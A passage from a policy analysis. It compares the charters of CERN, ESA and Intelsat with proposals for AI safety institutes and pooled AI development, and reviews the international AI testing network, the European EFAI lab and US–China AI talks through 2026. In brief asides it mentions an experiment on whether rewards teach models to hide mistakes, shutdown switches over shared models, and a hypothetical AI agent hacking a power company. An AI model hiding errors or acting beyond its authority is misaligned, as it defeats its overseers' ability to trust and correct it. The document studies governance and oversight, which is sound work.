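A safety institute's charter may prevent it from building models even if ministers want it to. The charter determines how many governments must agree before the institute takes on a new task, and whether those that disagree can block the task or only opt out of it. Willing members could still sign a separate treaty and build a model elsewhere, but they would lose access to the institute's staff, computers and budget, which are its main contribution on the stepping-stone view.

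### Purpose and excluded activities

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) restricts CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related work. CERN may do nothing for military requirements and must make its results generally available. It must also "confine its activities" to a list and has no power to do anything else.

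Within those limits CERN has grown a great deal. The original *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (UK Treaty Series, 1960) named the two particle accelerators it was to build, the larger with an energy above 10 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). By the late 1960s its members were planning one of about 300 GeV. According to a paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the new machine needed a site of 20 square kilometres, and the ground in Geneva was too unstable. The members therefore amended the convention to allow more than one laboratory, which meant they did not have to found a new organisation. The amendment took just over three years, from December 1967 to January 1971. CERN eventually built the machine next to its first site.

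ESRO's founders chose a broader purpose, "space research and technology". The word "technology" could cover communications satellites and even a rocket, which helps explain how governments could place Ariane under a body that had begun with science. The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1983) kept the phrase and added "space applications". A safety institute's founders would face a similar choice. An institute for "research on the safety of AI systems" would probably need to amend its charter before it could build a model for general use, while one for "research on safe AI and its applications" might not.

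CERN's other restrictions would work poorly for an AI institute. A ban on military work is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can help with medical research and cyberattacks. A duty to publish everything would cause a bigger problem, since the institute could not keep a dangerous model's weights secret. These rules would reassure members that the institute was harmless, but they would prevent it from running a joint frontier project.

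### Optional programmes

Only the members that choose an optional programme pay for it and run it. ESA's optional programmes cover rockets and applications satellites but not science. A proposal needs the support of a majority of all the members. Members then have three months to opt out, and those that don't are included. The participants sign a declaration that sets out the programme's phases, its expected cost and each country's share.

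A new phase needs the votes of two-thirds of the participants, and those voting in favour must pay at least two-thirds of the cost. A country that pays more than a third can therefore block the phase alone, although the others may arrange to continue without it. Any participant can also leave if costs rise more than 20 per cent above the agreed estimate. For an AI programme estimated at €500 million, that would mean costs above €600 million.

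The founders of ESA also tried to bring national programmes into the joint one "as completely as possible". Members agreed to tell the agency about each new civil space project before they defined it in detail, so that other members could take on a significant share of the work. The AI equivalent would be a duty to tell the institute before training a large model and to offer the other members a part in the work. None of the other charters comes as close to requiring members to pool their projects. But ESA's members promised only their best endeavours, and many still have national space programmes half a century later.

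### Voting, amendments and new members

CERN and ESA can start new programmes by majority vote, but both need every member's acceptance to amend their conventions. The difference matters more as membership grows, because unanimity becomes harder to reach.

| Chance that each member agrees | All 12 agree | At least 8 agree (two-thirds) | At least 7 agree (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
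| 70% | 1% | 72% | 88% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 19% | 39% |

A proposal that most members like can easily fail if every member has a veto. If each of 20 members has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing and decides independently, the chance of unanimity is only 12 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so unanimity is more common than this calculation suggests. Still, an institute that admits many countries early on may become much harder to change, which is one reason CERN and ESA require a unanimous vote to admit a new member.

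ESA can also offer associate membership or let an outside country join a single programme and vote on matters that concern only that programme. An AI institute could use a similar rule to bring a country with useful chips or data into one project without giving it a veto over the charter.

Ratification can be slow even when governments agree. ESA's Convention was signed in May 1975 but came into force only in October 1980, when France became the last of the ten required countries to ratify it. ESA had begun work in the meantime because its predecessor organisations still gave it a legal basis. A new AI body with no predecessor would not have that advantage.

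Article 352 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) lets governments act to meet one of the EU's objectives even if the treaties give no specific power to do so. The European Commission has to propose the measure, the European Parliament has to consent, and all 27 governments in the Council have to agree. The EU can therefore take on new tasks without amending its treaties, but any government can veto them.

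Governments cannot use the clause to pursue foreign and security policy objectives, and in 1996 the European Court of Justice ruled that they cannot use it to make changes that would in effect amend the treaties. If an AI institute had a similar clause, a reluctant member could argue that a frontier model was a security matter, or that building one would turn the institute into a different organisation.

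### Who owns the computers and the results

Intelsat's members changed the rules on who owned its satellites. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) made the members joint owners, in proportion to what each had paid. The permanent agreement, the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), made Intelsat the owner and gave each member a financial stake in it. Either arrangement would work for a computing cluster, but the second makes it easier for an institute to put the cluster to a new use, because it does not have to negotiate with a dozen owners.

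Charter rules for model weights are harder to write, because members can copy the weights. ESA owns the satellites and equipment from an optional programme on behalf of the participants, but any member that helped to pay can ask for the products for its own purposes. A member that leaves keeps the rights it has already acquired. These rules let a country order more rockets. If an institute applied them unchanged to an AI model, each participant could get a copy of the weights, develop it further at home and then leave, so one joint model might become several national ones.

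Intelsat did not stop its members from building separate systems. Under the permanent agreement, a member planning its own international satellites had to consult the others to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the members' assembly could only make recommendations. American launch terms that protected Intelsat had already strengthened France's case for building its own rocket. Giving a joint AI developer exclusive rights might similarly drive dissatisfied members to build a rival.

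### Intelsat's two stages

Intelsat is the best example here of governments writing a charter that they planned to replace. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States led in satellite technology, wanted a global system quickly and preferred to negotiate with a small group. In 1964 its partners accepted terms that favoured the United States in exchange for a promise to renegotiate later.

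Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which gave the United States just over 60 per cent. New members could together receive no more than 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. But the most important decisions, such as the choice of satellites and the budget, needed 12.5 percentage points of support beyond the largest member's votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, so the United States also needed at least one European partner. For certain urgent matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after 60 days.

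The 1964 agreement set a timetable for its replacement. Intelsat's committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for a new agreement to take effect by January 1970. They settled the text in May 1971, and it came into force in February 1973, about three years late. The first agreement stayed in force until then, so the satellites kept working and the United States kept its majority, which may have given it less reason to hurry.

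The permanent agreement capped any member's votes on the board at 40 per cent. It also ended management of the system by Comsat, an American company, after a six-year transition. An important decision needed two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three of the board's roughly 20 governors. The United States could therefore stop a proposal from getting two-thirds of the votes, but about 17 other governors could still pass it.

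The political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses a formal model to argue that when governments do not know how the gains from cooperation will be divided, they do better to limit an agreement's duration and renegotiate once they have some experience of it. In her model, renegotiation is less useful when outside events ("noise") can hide how well the agreement is working. Her main example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments first adopted for 25 years and extended indefinitely in 1995.

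Nobody knows which members would gain most from a joint AI model, and that uncertainty favours a short first agreement. But if accidents became rarer after a safety institute opened, its members might not know whether to credit the institute, better commercial models or luck.

Intelsat's two stages are better evidence about sharing control than about moving from research to building, because Intelsat built satellites from the start and its members renegotiated who would run it. For a safety institute, a fixed review date could give supporters of pooling a deadline for preparing a detailed proposal, or it could let ministers put off every demand for pooling until the review.

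### Powers that the charter does not mention

An institute's director might argue that the charter allows a new activity even though it doesn't mention it. Lawyers call powers of this kind "implied powers". The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), which followed the murder of Folke Bernadotte, a UN mediator, in Jerusalem in 1948. The UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from the responsible government, although the UN Charter didn't mention such a power.

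The judges decided that the UN could, because it sends people on dangerous missions and could not do this work properly without being able to protect them. In its summary of the opinion, the International Court of Justice treats powers essential to an organisation's functions as a "necessary implication" of its charter.

The American judge Hackworth did not accept that the UN could claim on behalf of the victim as well as for its own losses. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, he argued that the UN had only the powers its members had delegated to it. He would have allowed an implied power only where the UN needed it to exercise a power the Charter expressly granted. He saw no such need here, since the victim's own government could make the claim.

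The court set a clearer limit in 1996. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked it whether using nuclear weapons in war would be illegal. By 11 votes to 3, the judges refused to answer. They accepted that the WHO could study what nuclear weapons do to people's health and prepare for the consequences, but found that this work did not depend on whether using the weapons was legal. Each international organisation has a special field, and questions about the use of force and disarmament belonged to other parts of the UN.

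These opinions would probably justify small extensions of a safety institute's powers. An institute whose job is to test models can reasonably claim the power to buy computers, and it might also claim the power to train a small model for an experiment that it cannot do otherwise. The opinions would probably not justify training a frontier model for members to use, because that is a different function. If the charter expressly forbids such training, the institute cannot claim an implied power to do it.

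An institute's council would usually settle such questions itself, and a member that objected would have to decide whether to pursue the dispute. CERN's convention allows members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, and ESA's provides for binding arbitration. If nobody objects to several small extensions, the next one may look routine. Expanding this way would be cultivated spillover, but it depends on members not objecting, and governments would notice a frontier training run.

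### Two designs for AI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adapts Intelsat's rules into a draft treaty for building AGI. He presents it as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The organisation it would create would build AI from the start, so it is a model of pooled development rather than of a safety institute, but its rules show how founders could postpone some decisions.

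MacAskill wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, although he lists this aim last. The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever came first. Members would need the organisation's permission for any domestic training run above 10²⁷ operations, and the organisation could change that limit as the technology improved. The organisation would own the models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

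Votes would be based on investment. The United States would have a 52 per cent share, the eight other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that respect the training limit 10 per cent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while major ones, including treaty amendments, would need two-thirds.

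MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but his draft treaty omits this condition. Under the draft, the United States could amend the treaty alone if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares did not count, because it would then have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent.

The timing of the renegotiation is another weakness. By the 1970s other countries could credibly plan satellites of their own, but a country in control of the first AGI might have little reason to give up any power afterwards. As some protection against this, MacAskill proposes that the founders each hold part of the encrypted model weights and all have switches that could shut down the data centres. But the draft does not settle what happens if the members miss the deadline, as Intelsat's members did.

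The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes a body much closer to a research institute that can grow. Under CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, the body might not work on the world's most advanced systems at first, but it would have the foundations to do so "one day". At least a quarter of its resources would go to basic research on reliable AI. Other programmes would build large general-purpose models and develop uses for them, so the body could train such models without its members first amending its mission.

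CFG proposes two levels of membership. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive work, while partial members would pay less and see only safer projects. Strategic decisions, including admitting new members, would need large majorities of both the full members and the founders. Members would also adopt in advance a "Responsible Governance Plan" that would add checks when models reached particular levels of capability. For example, a dangerous advance in AI's knowledge of biology might trigger wider security vetting. The plan is about oversight, but founders could use the same method to expand an institute's tasks, letting it train larger models once it had passed a security test.

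CFG prefers to set up the institute as a joint undertaking, a type of public-private partnership under EU law, because a new treaty organisation would take too long. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing joint undertaking, was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. EU governments can also give a joint undertaking new tasks without unanimous agreement, by amending the regulation that created it. In 2024 they amended EuroHPC's regulation to add AI computing centres to its work.

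The disadvantage is that only EU governments vote on such amendments. CFG wants Britain, Canada and Switzerland among the founders, but the EU could change the institute's legal basis without their consent. Those governments might hesitate to put billions of euros and their most sensitive research into it.

### One request under two charters

Suppose a 12-member safety institute wants to run the experiment described earlier, on whether rewards can teach models to hide mistakes, using two models close to the frontier in size. The experiment would cost €600 million. Eight members support it, three are not interested, and one, whose companies lead the market, opposes it.

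The narrow charter in the table has a closed list of activities, like CERN's, and lets the institute "study and test" AI systems. The open charter covers "research and technology for safe AI" and follows ESA's rules on optional programmes.

| Question | Narrow charter | Open charter |
|---|---|---|
| Does the purpose cover training? | Doubtful, because the list mentions only study and testing | Yes |
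| Could the power be implied? | Perhaps for a small model, but a company could run this experiment | No need |
| Who has to agree? | All 12 members, to amend the charter | 7 of the 12 |
| How long might approval take? | About three years, as at CERN | A vote, then three months for members to opt out |
| Who pays? | All 12 | The 8 in favour, about €75 million each |
| What can the opponent do? | Block it | Stay out |

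Under the narrow charter, the request fails, and the institute has to experiment on smaller models or pay a company to train the large ones. Paying a company might produce the same scientific result, but the staff would learn less about large training runs and the members would own no new computers. The institute would remain encapsulated even though two-thirds of its members wanted it to do more.

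Under the open charter, the eight supporters go ahead, beginning with a design phase and a security review. The main training run needs votes from at least six of them, who must together account for at least €400 million of the cost. If the cost estimate rises above €720 million, any supporter may leave.

After the experiment, the eight members own two models close to the frontier. Under ESA's rule on products, each member could ask for a copy to use at home. The members have then paid for and trained joint models, and acquired the right to use them, without voting for pooled development. This is the clearest route from safety research to pooled development in any of these charters. Founders who wanted only research could require the institute to delete the weights after the experiment, while those who wanted to keep the choice open could require a separate vote before anyone used the models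 for another purpose.

A member that opposes the programme could also argue that it affects every country, since a thief could use a stolen model against any of them. ESA denies members outside a programme a vote only on matters that concern only that programme. An AI charter would need a more precise rule, such as giving all members a say over security but not over the budget.

### Whether an open mandate would keep rivals away

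A government that fears pooled development has good reason to avoid an institute that could grow into it. China might suspect that its test data would help an American-led project, and the United States might fear that a charter that allowed expansion would give others access to its models. Both could more easily join an institute that could never build AI. European space organisations offer some evidence for this. Four countries joined ESRO, which built satellites, but not ELDO, which built rockets, and they might have stayed out of a single body that did both.

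Optional programmes answer part of the objection, because no member has to pay for a model it does not want. But a rival's main fear is that others will build one, and opting out does not prevent that. The charter could also bar the institute from using a member's data or methods to build models without that member's consent. Members would have to trust the institute to keep safety research and model-building separate, which would be difficult if the same researchers did both.

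Letting members leave easily might also help, because a government then risks less by joining. Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice under the first agreement, whereas CERN's had to stay for seven years and ESA's for six. But the other members could not rely on money from a government that could leave quickly, so this rule is better suited to an institute that exchanges findings than to one that has to pay for a data centre.

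Different levels of membership would let rivals take part in low-risk research while allies shared sensitive work. MacAskill would invite China to join his proposed organisation as a non-founding member, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founders partly to make China more likely to join. Because the United States would hold most of the votes, China would have little influence and might prefer to stay out and keep building its own models.

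Another option is two separate organisations. Rivals could join a research institute with a narrow charter, while a smaller group of allies could sign a separate agreement to build models and use the institute's published tests. The research institute would be easier to join because it could not expand. But the allies would have to find their own staff, computers and money, and the rivals would be no closer to building AI with them.

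## What AI institutions have done from 2023 to December 2026

Governments have so far used separate bodies for testing AI together and for building it together. The Network links national institutes that test models, and EFAI, the European lab, is supposed to develop new kinds of AI. France and the European Commission take part in both, so the two bodies offer early evidence on whether joint safety work leads governments to build AI together. The evidence is thin because it covers barely three years and EFAI has not started work.

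### Ten members and loose terms

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. At first the institutes cooperated in pairs. In April 2024, for example, the United States and Britain agreed that their institutes would cooperate closely. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a wider network in May at an AI summit in Seoul, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

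In the network's founding document, the Seoul Statement, the signatories promised to advance "the science of AI safety" but set no specific goals. The statement said cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and resources, developing best practices, and exchanging tests or writing them together. CERN's convention, by contrast, lists what CERN may do, and ESA's sets out how members start a new programme. The Seoul Statement gave its signatories no procedure for attempting something larger together, though it did not stop them from doing so.

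The ten members that took part were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had also signed the Seoul Statement but did not become separate members. The European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, represents the EU.

Before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, CSIS warned that even light cooperation would take members' staff time and possibly money. The G7, the OECD, the UN and several other bodies were already seeking time from the same small group of officials. A project to pool AI development would also need many of those officials, so the Network could in principle hinder it.

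CSIS also thought the Network would help the United States extend its leadership. Any common safety practices would mostly affect American companies, so American officials would benefit from working with the AI Office, which was about to draw up codes of practice for developers of the largest models. A government with this motive wants to influence other countries' rules and does not need to build anything with them.

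### From joint tests to common methods

For the first meeting, in San Francisco, several members jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as a pilot exercise. They did not need special access from Meta because anyone can download the model's weights. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered additional languages, as well as AI agents, which are models that use other software to carry out tasks.

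Two institutes can test the same model correctly and report very different results. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing each of a set of cyberattack tasks every time it tries. One institute gives it a single attempt at each task and reports a success rate of 20 per cent. Another allows ten attempts at each task and counts any success. If the attempts are independent, the second institute will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Ministers who compared the two figures might think they described different models.

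The members discussed such problems in San Diego in December 2025. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists what they agreed on. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and say how uncertain the results are. They should also test models in different languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

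The members disagreed on some points. Some evaluators start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real-world harm, while others only measure performance on public tests. Members also could not agree on how flexible a standard report should be, or how much to reveal about methods that might help someone misuse a model.

The members published their first guidance document in 2026, when they met in Seoul during a machine-learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as advice for third-party evaluators, people who test models they did not develop. The guidance covers choosing goals and tests, keeping settings and scoring comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities, and keeping records that help find errors. The members plan to write more, particularly on agents.

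Three national institutes also wrote papers on the questions left unresolved in San Diego. Singapore's paper explains how to test a whole AI system, including the software around the model. France's advises evaluators with little time or computing power to ask first what decision a test will inform, then start with quick tests and run more thorough ones only if the quick tests find something. Canada's favours openness but recommends withholding details that could help people make weapons, attack computers or get past a model's safeguards.

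Canada's advice concerns publication, so members could still exchange such details in private. Partners in a joint development project would have to share far more, including the model's weights. Through the Network, members have practiced agreeing on methods, but they have gained little experience in guarding shared secrets, and the stepping-stone view depends on that experience.

### Whether the Network has grown

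In December 2025 the members also removed "safety" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the pace of AI development and the group's long-term priorities. The announcement links better testing to public trust, and trust to wider use of AI. It uses the word "safety" only when giving the Network's old name.

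National politics probably contributed to the change. Britain had already renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States had turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. A neutral name may have made it easier for the American government to stay.

| | At the launch in 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine countries and the EU | The same |
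| Subject | The science of AI safety | Measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
| Main results | A pilot joint test | Guidance for evaluators, members' papers and further joint tests |
| Power to demand models or set binding rules | No | No |

The Network now produces more than it did, but on a narrower subject and with no more authority. Joint tests showed that members needed common methods, and members then wrote some, which is functional spillover on a small scale. But each new task has still been about testing. This pattern looks like encapsulation, although it is too early to be sure, since ESRO had existed for seven years before its members agreed to let it develop communications satellites.

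The Network has at least lasted. Raimondo launched it under President Biden, and the United States was still a member in 2026 under President Trump, who had reversed much of Biden's AI policy. INTOR also survived a political break and, like the Network, was cheap and attracted little publicity.

### How the European lab came about

European plans for a joint lab developed separately. According to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026), the Commission announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it at a digital sovereignty summit in Berlin that November. Bertuzzi's *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (2026) reported that France, Germany and the Commission were driving the plan and expected to launch the lab in late March.

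EFAI appears to be the result. Like the planned lab, it is a non-profit with public and private backers. France, Germany and the Commission founded it with Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, and launched it about eight months late. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it is expected to begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

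That would still be less than two years after the first announcement, compared with 31 years from INTOR to the construction of ITER. EFAI's founders can use existing computers, and they did not have to negotiate a new treaty. They are setting it up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, an EU legal form that lets three or more member states run a digital project together. This legal form gave EU countries a quick way to create a council, a budget and rules without borrowing them from a safety institute.

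The founders' reasons for wanting a lab have little to do with safety. At the Berlin summit, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that digital sovereignty mattered for Europe's economy, security and defence, according to the German government's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* (2025). The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) gives similar reasons and adds that the lab should keep talented researchers in Europe and lead to new companies. The lab would take on research that is too long-term for private investors and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have.

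| | The Network | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| National members | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland |
| EU participant | European AI Office | European Commission |
| Main purpose | Agree on how to measure what AI can do | Develop new AI in Europe |
| Main reasons given | Public trust and comparable tests | Sovereignty, competitiveness and talent |
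| Resources | The members' own institutes | Over €1 billion, plus public computing power |

France is the only country with its own seat in the Network that also helped to found EFAI. Germany, which did as much as any country to start the lab, is represented in the Network only through the AI Office, which represents every EU member. If working together in the Network had persuaded governments to build AI together, we might expect Britain, Canada or Japan to have joined France. Their absence is only weak evidence that it didn't, because all of EFAI's founders are EU countries and other countries may not have been able to join.

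The founders fit Moravcsik's theory better, because they would gain from pooling. None has a world-leading AI company, although France's Mistral develops large models. The Oxford Martin *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in the same month as the Berlin summit, is meant for countries in this position. France pushed for the Ariane rocket out of a similar wish for independence.

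Wanting independence does not automatically lead governments to pool development, however. In April 2026 the AI Office asked more than 100 experts how Europe could become stronger in frontier AI. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that they put private investment first, along with the computing power and energy it needs. Only some also recommended selective backing for risky projects. The experts also thought Europe should secure access to foreign models, and saw an opportunity in working with trusted partners in the same position. A government could follow most of this advice without developing AI jointly with others.

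### Whether EFAI counts as pooled development

EFAI's founders will share a lab and computing power, as pooled development requires. But private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million of the funding over five years and may expect a say in what the lab does.

The founders are also keeping their national programmes. The Élysée says EFAI will add to the support for Europe's existing AI companies, not replace it. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, an assessment of the earlier plan, reports that the lab was meant to hand over promising projects once private investors were willing to pay for them. If EFAI works this way, separate companies might end up owning the most valuable models, and the member states would never have to decide together how to use them.

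It is also uncertain whether EFAI will build frontier AI. The announcement promises work "beyond large language models", the type of model behind today's chatbots. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the planned lab's early priorities as reinforcement learning, agents, AI for robots and other machines, and "world models", which learn to predict how an environment will change. Leading companies already rely on reinforcement learning and agents. World models could one day produce the most capable general-purpose systems, or they might remain a specialised tool.

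Participating countries intend to provide 100 million GPU hours a year for five years, which would be enough computing power for serious work. GPUs are the kind of chip that trains most AI models, and 100 million hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 of them running day and night. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for a modern chip during training, together they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

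That total is 14 times the 10²⁵ operations above which EU law puts extra duties on a model's developer, but only a seventh of the 10²⁷ above which MacAskill's draft treaty would make countries ask permission for a training run. The lab would have to divide its chips among many experiments, so its largest model would use much less than the total.

Money will be a tighter limit if costs keep rising. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. It also estimates that development costs grow by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a frontier model cost €1 billion in 2027, one in 2030 would cost about €43 billion. EFAI's private partners have promised an average of €160 million a year. The lab can't match the leading companies by copying their methods, which is a good reason to try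 different ones.

EFAI is best described as pooled AI research that could turn into pooled development if one of its approaches worked. Its members have postponed the hardest questions, such as who would control a dangerous model. The lab's commitment to open science makes those questions easier to avoid for now, because public results don't need guarding. If the lab built a model that could help with serious cyberattacks, its members would have to choose between openness and security.

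Another European project is closer to the frontier but involves less pooling. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition that will pay for one project to train a large European frontier model. The Commission runs it with EuroHPC, which has gone from buying computers for science to helping choose who trains a frontier model. This is a clearer case of one task leading to another than anything in the Network's history, and it started with shared computers. Governments that own a large computer together soon have to decide what to run on it, a decision that sharing a testing method doesn't require.

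In the formal models of AI races, a lab like EFAI would count as an extra competitor unless it replaced existing ones. At the end of the conference where EFAI was launched, French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. He was announcing a separate pledge by eight companies, but his remark suggests that pooling within Europe is compatible with racing against everyone else.

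### What passed from testing to building

The European AI Office is the strongest link between the two kinds of work because it represents the EU in the Network and ran the expert forum on building frontier AI. Its officials could apply what they learn from one task to the other, or introduce colleagues in other countries who might help. However, the AI Office has both tasks because it is the Commission's main AI department, and the Commission would probably have asked it to run the forum even without the Network.

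Some ideas about safety have also reached the European project. OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in a database of national and international AI policies, lists safety testing among the initiative's plans for developing advanced models. The Network's members have published guidance on comparable tests that would be useful for this. But any responsible developer needs to test its models, and EFAI could use the guidance without ever having belonged to the Network.

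CFG recommends that the lab model itself partly on how Matt Clifford helped found Britain's AI Safety Institute, so that it can set up fast and win political support. This is a think tank's advice, and its example is a national institute. But safety work could plausibly help joint AI development in this way, because governments have few other recent examples of public bodies that hired AI specialists quickly.

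Less is clear about who will work at EFAI. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one member of its advisory committee, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish AI research institute IDEAS. That is too little to tell where the lab will find its staff, and it will do most of its hiring after it opens. If many of its engineers or managers then came from national safety institutes, as ITER's designers came from INTOR, that would strengthen the case for the stepping-stone view. Given EFAI's plans for early 2027, this could be checked within a year or two.

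### The United States and China

China does not belong to the Network but has negotiated directly with the United States. In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. They also agreed to prepare a memorandum on military crisis communications and to extend a trade truce by two months.

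An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent running on servers in China broke into the computers of an American power company, officials in Washington would need to know quickly whether someone had ordered an attack or a company had lost control of its software. With a channel, they could ask a named Chinese official, who could find out and reply, perhaps with evidence that the company had shut the agent down. The two sides would need to name contacts and agree on what counts as an incident, but neither would have to show the other a model.

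Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of agreed procedure easier for rivals to share, and it creates little pressure to do more. It might even make the race easier to tolerate by reducing the chance of a crisis.

The timing fits the common-cause view. The agreement came from a meeting where the two presidents also discussed tariffs, rare earths and Iran, not from years of joint research. Worsening relations could interrupt the AI talks, as they did the Shuttle–Salyut plan. The two sides extend their truce by only two months at a time, which does not suggest much confidence in the future.

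Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful and saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This is close to political spillover. For AI, a sign of it would be the two sides moving from reporting incidents to investigating them jointly. Investigators would need to see records of what an agent had done and perhaps test the model behind it, which would require much more trust than a telephone call.

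### Whether safety work has replaced anything

Supporters of safety institutes have sometimes argued that safety lets AI move faster, which is the effect their critics worry about. CSIS compares AI safety to the brakes on a car, without which people would drive much more slowly. It offers this as a reason to support the institutes, because safer AI would win public trust and spread more quickly. In the formal models, the same effect, called risk compensation, is a drawback.

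AI companies also welcomed the institutes. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others asked Congress to establish the American institute in law, and argued that its work would help the United States to lead in AI. CSIS expected that companies might tell customers that their models had passed an institute's tests, as carmakers advertise crash ratings. This supports the idea that testing can make a continued race more acceptable, but it doesn't show that the companies or their governments would otherwise have agreed to build AI jointly.

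Proof of substitution would require evidence such as a minister turning down a joint project because the Network already existed. The British announcement of the new name and AISI's accounts of the Network's work don't argue that the Network makes a joint project unnecessary. They present testing as a way to build trust and help evaluators. But officials who wanted to use the Network as an excuse to reject a joint project would be more likely to do so in a private budget meeting than in a press release, so public statements can't rule out substitution.

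France is better evidence. It has belonged to the Network since the beginning and still became one of the main supporters of a European lab. The European Commission did the same. Joint safety work has therefore not satisfied every government that takes part in it, which counts against a strong version of the substitute view. Without the Network, France might have pushed harder or for a more ambitious lab, but nothing in its stated reasons suggests this.

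Britain and Canada may provide a more useful test later. The earlier European plan was open to international partners, and CFG named British, Canadian and Swiss partners as particularly valuable. If EFAI invited these countries to join and one of them refused because it already cooperated on testing, that would directly support the substitute view. If a Network member joined and sent staff from its safety institute, that would similarly support the stepping-stone view.

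Public calls for cooperation have also continued since the Network began. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States or China. They promised to have outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

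Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He evidently thought existing cooperation was inadequate. The Paris Call is harder to interpret because its signatories wanted to do more than the Network does, but a government might also offer a voluntary promise to avoid a binding one, as critics said of the Asia-Pacific Partnership.

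Both initiatives call for better oversight of AI that companies and countries build separately. They show that the Network has not ended the demand for common rules, but they do not show how many people ever wanted governments to build AI together. In Europe, where governments have started to build it together, the demand for this came mostly from people worried about falling behind.
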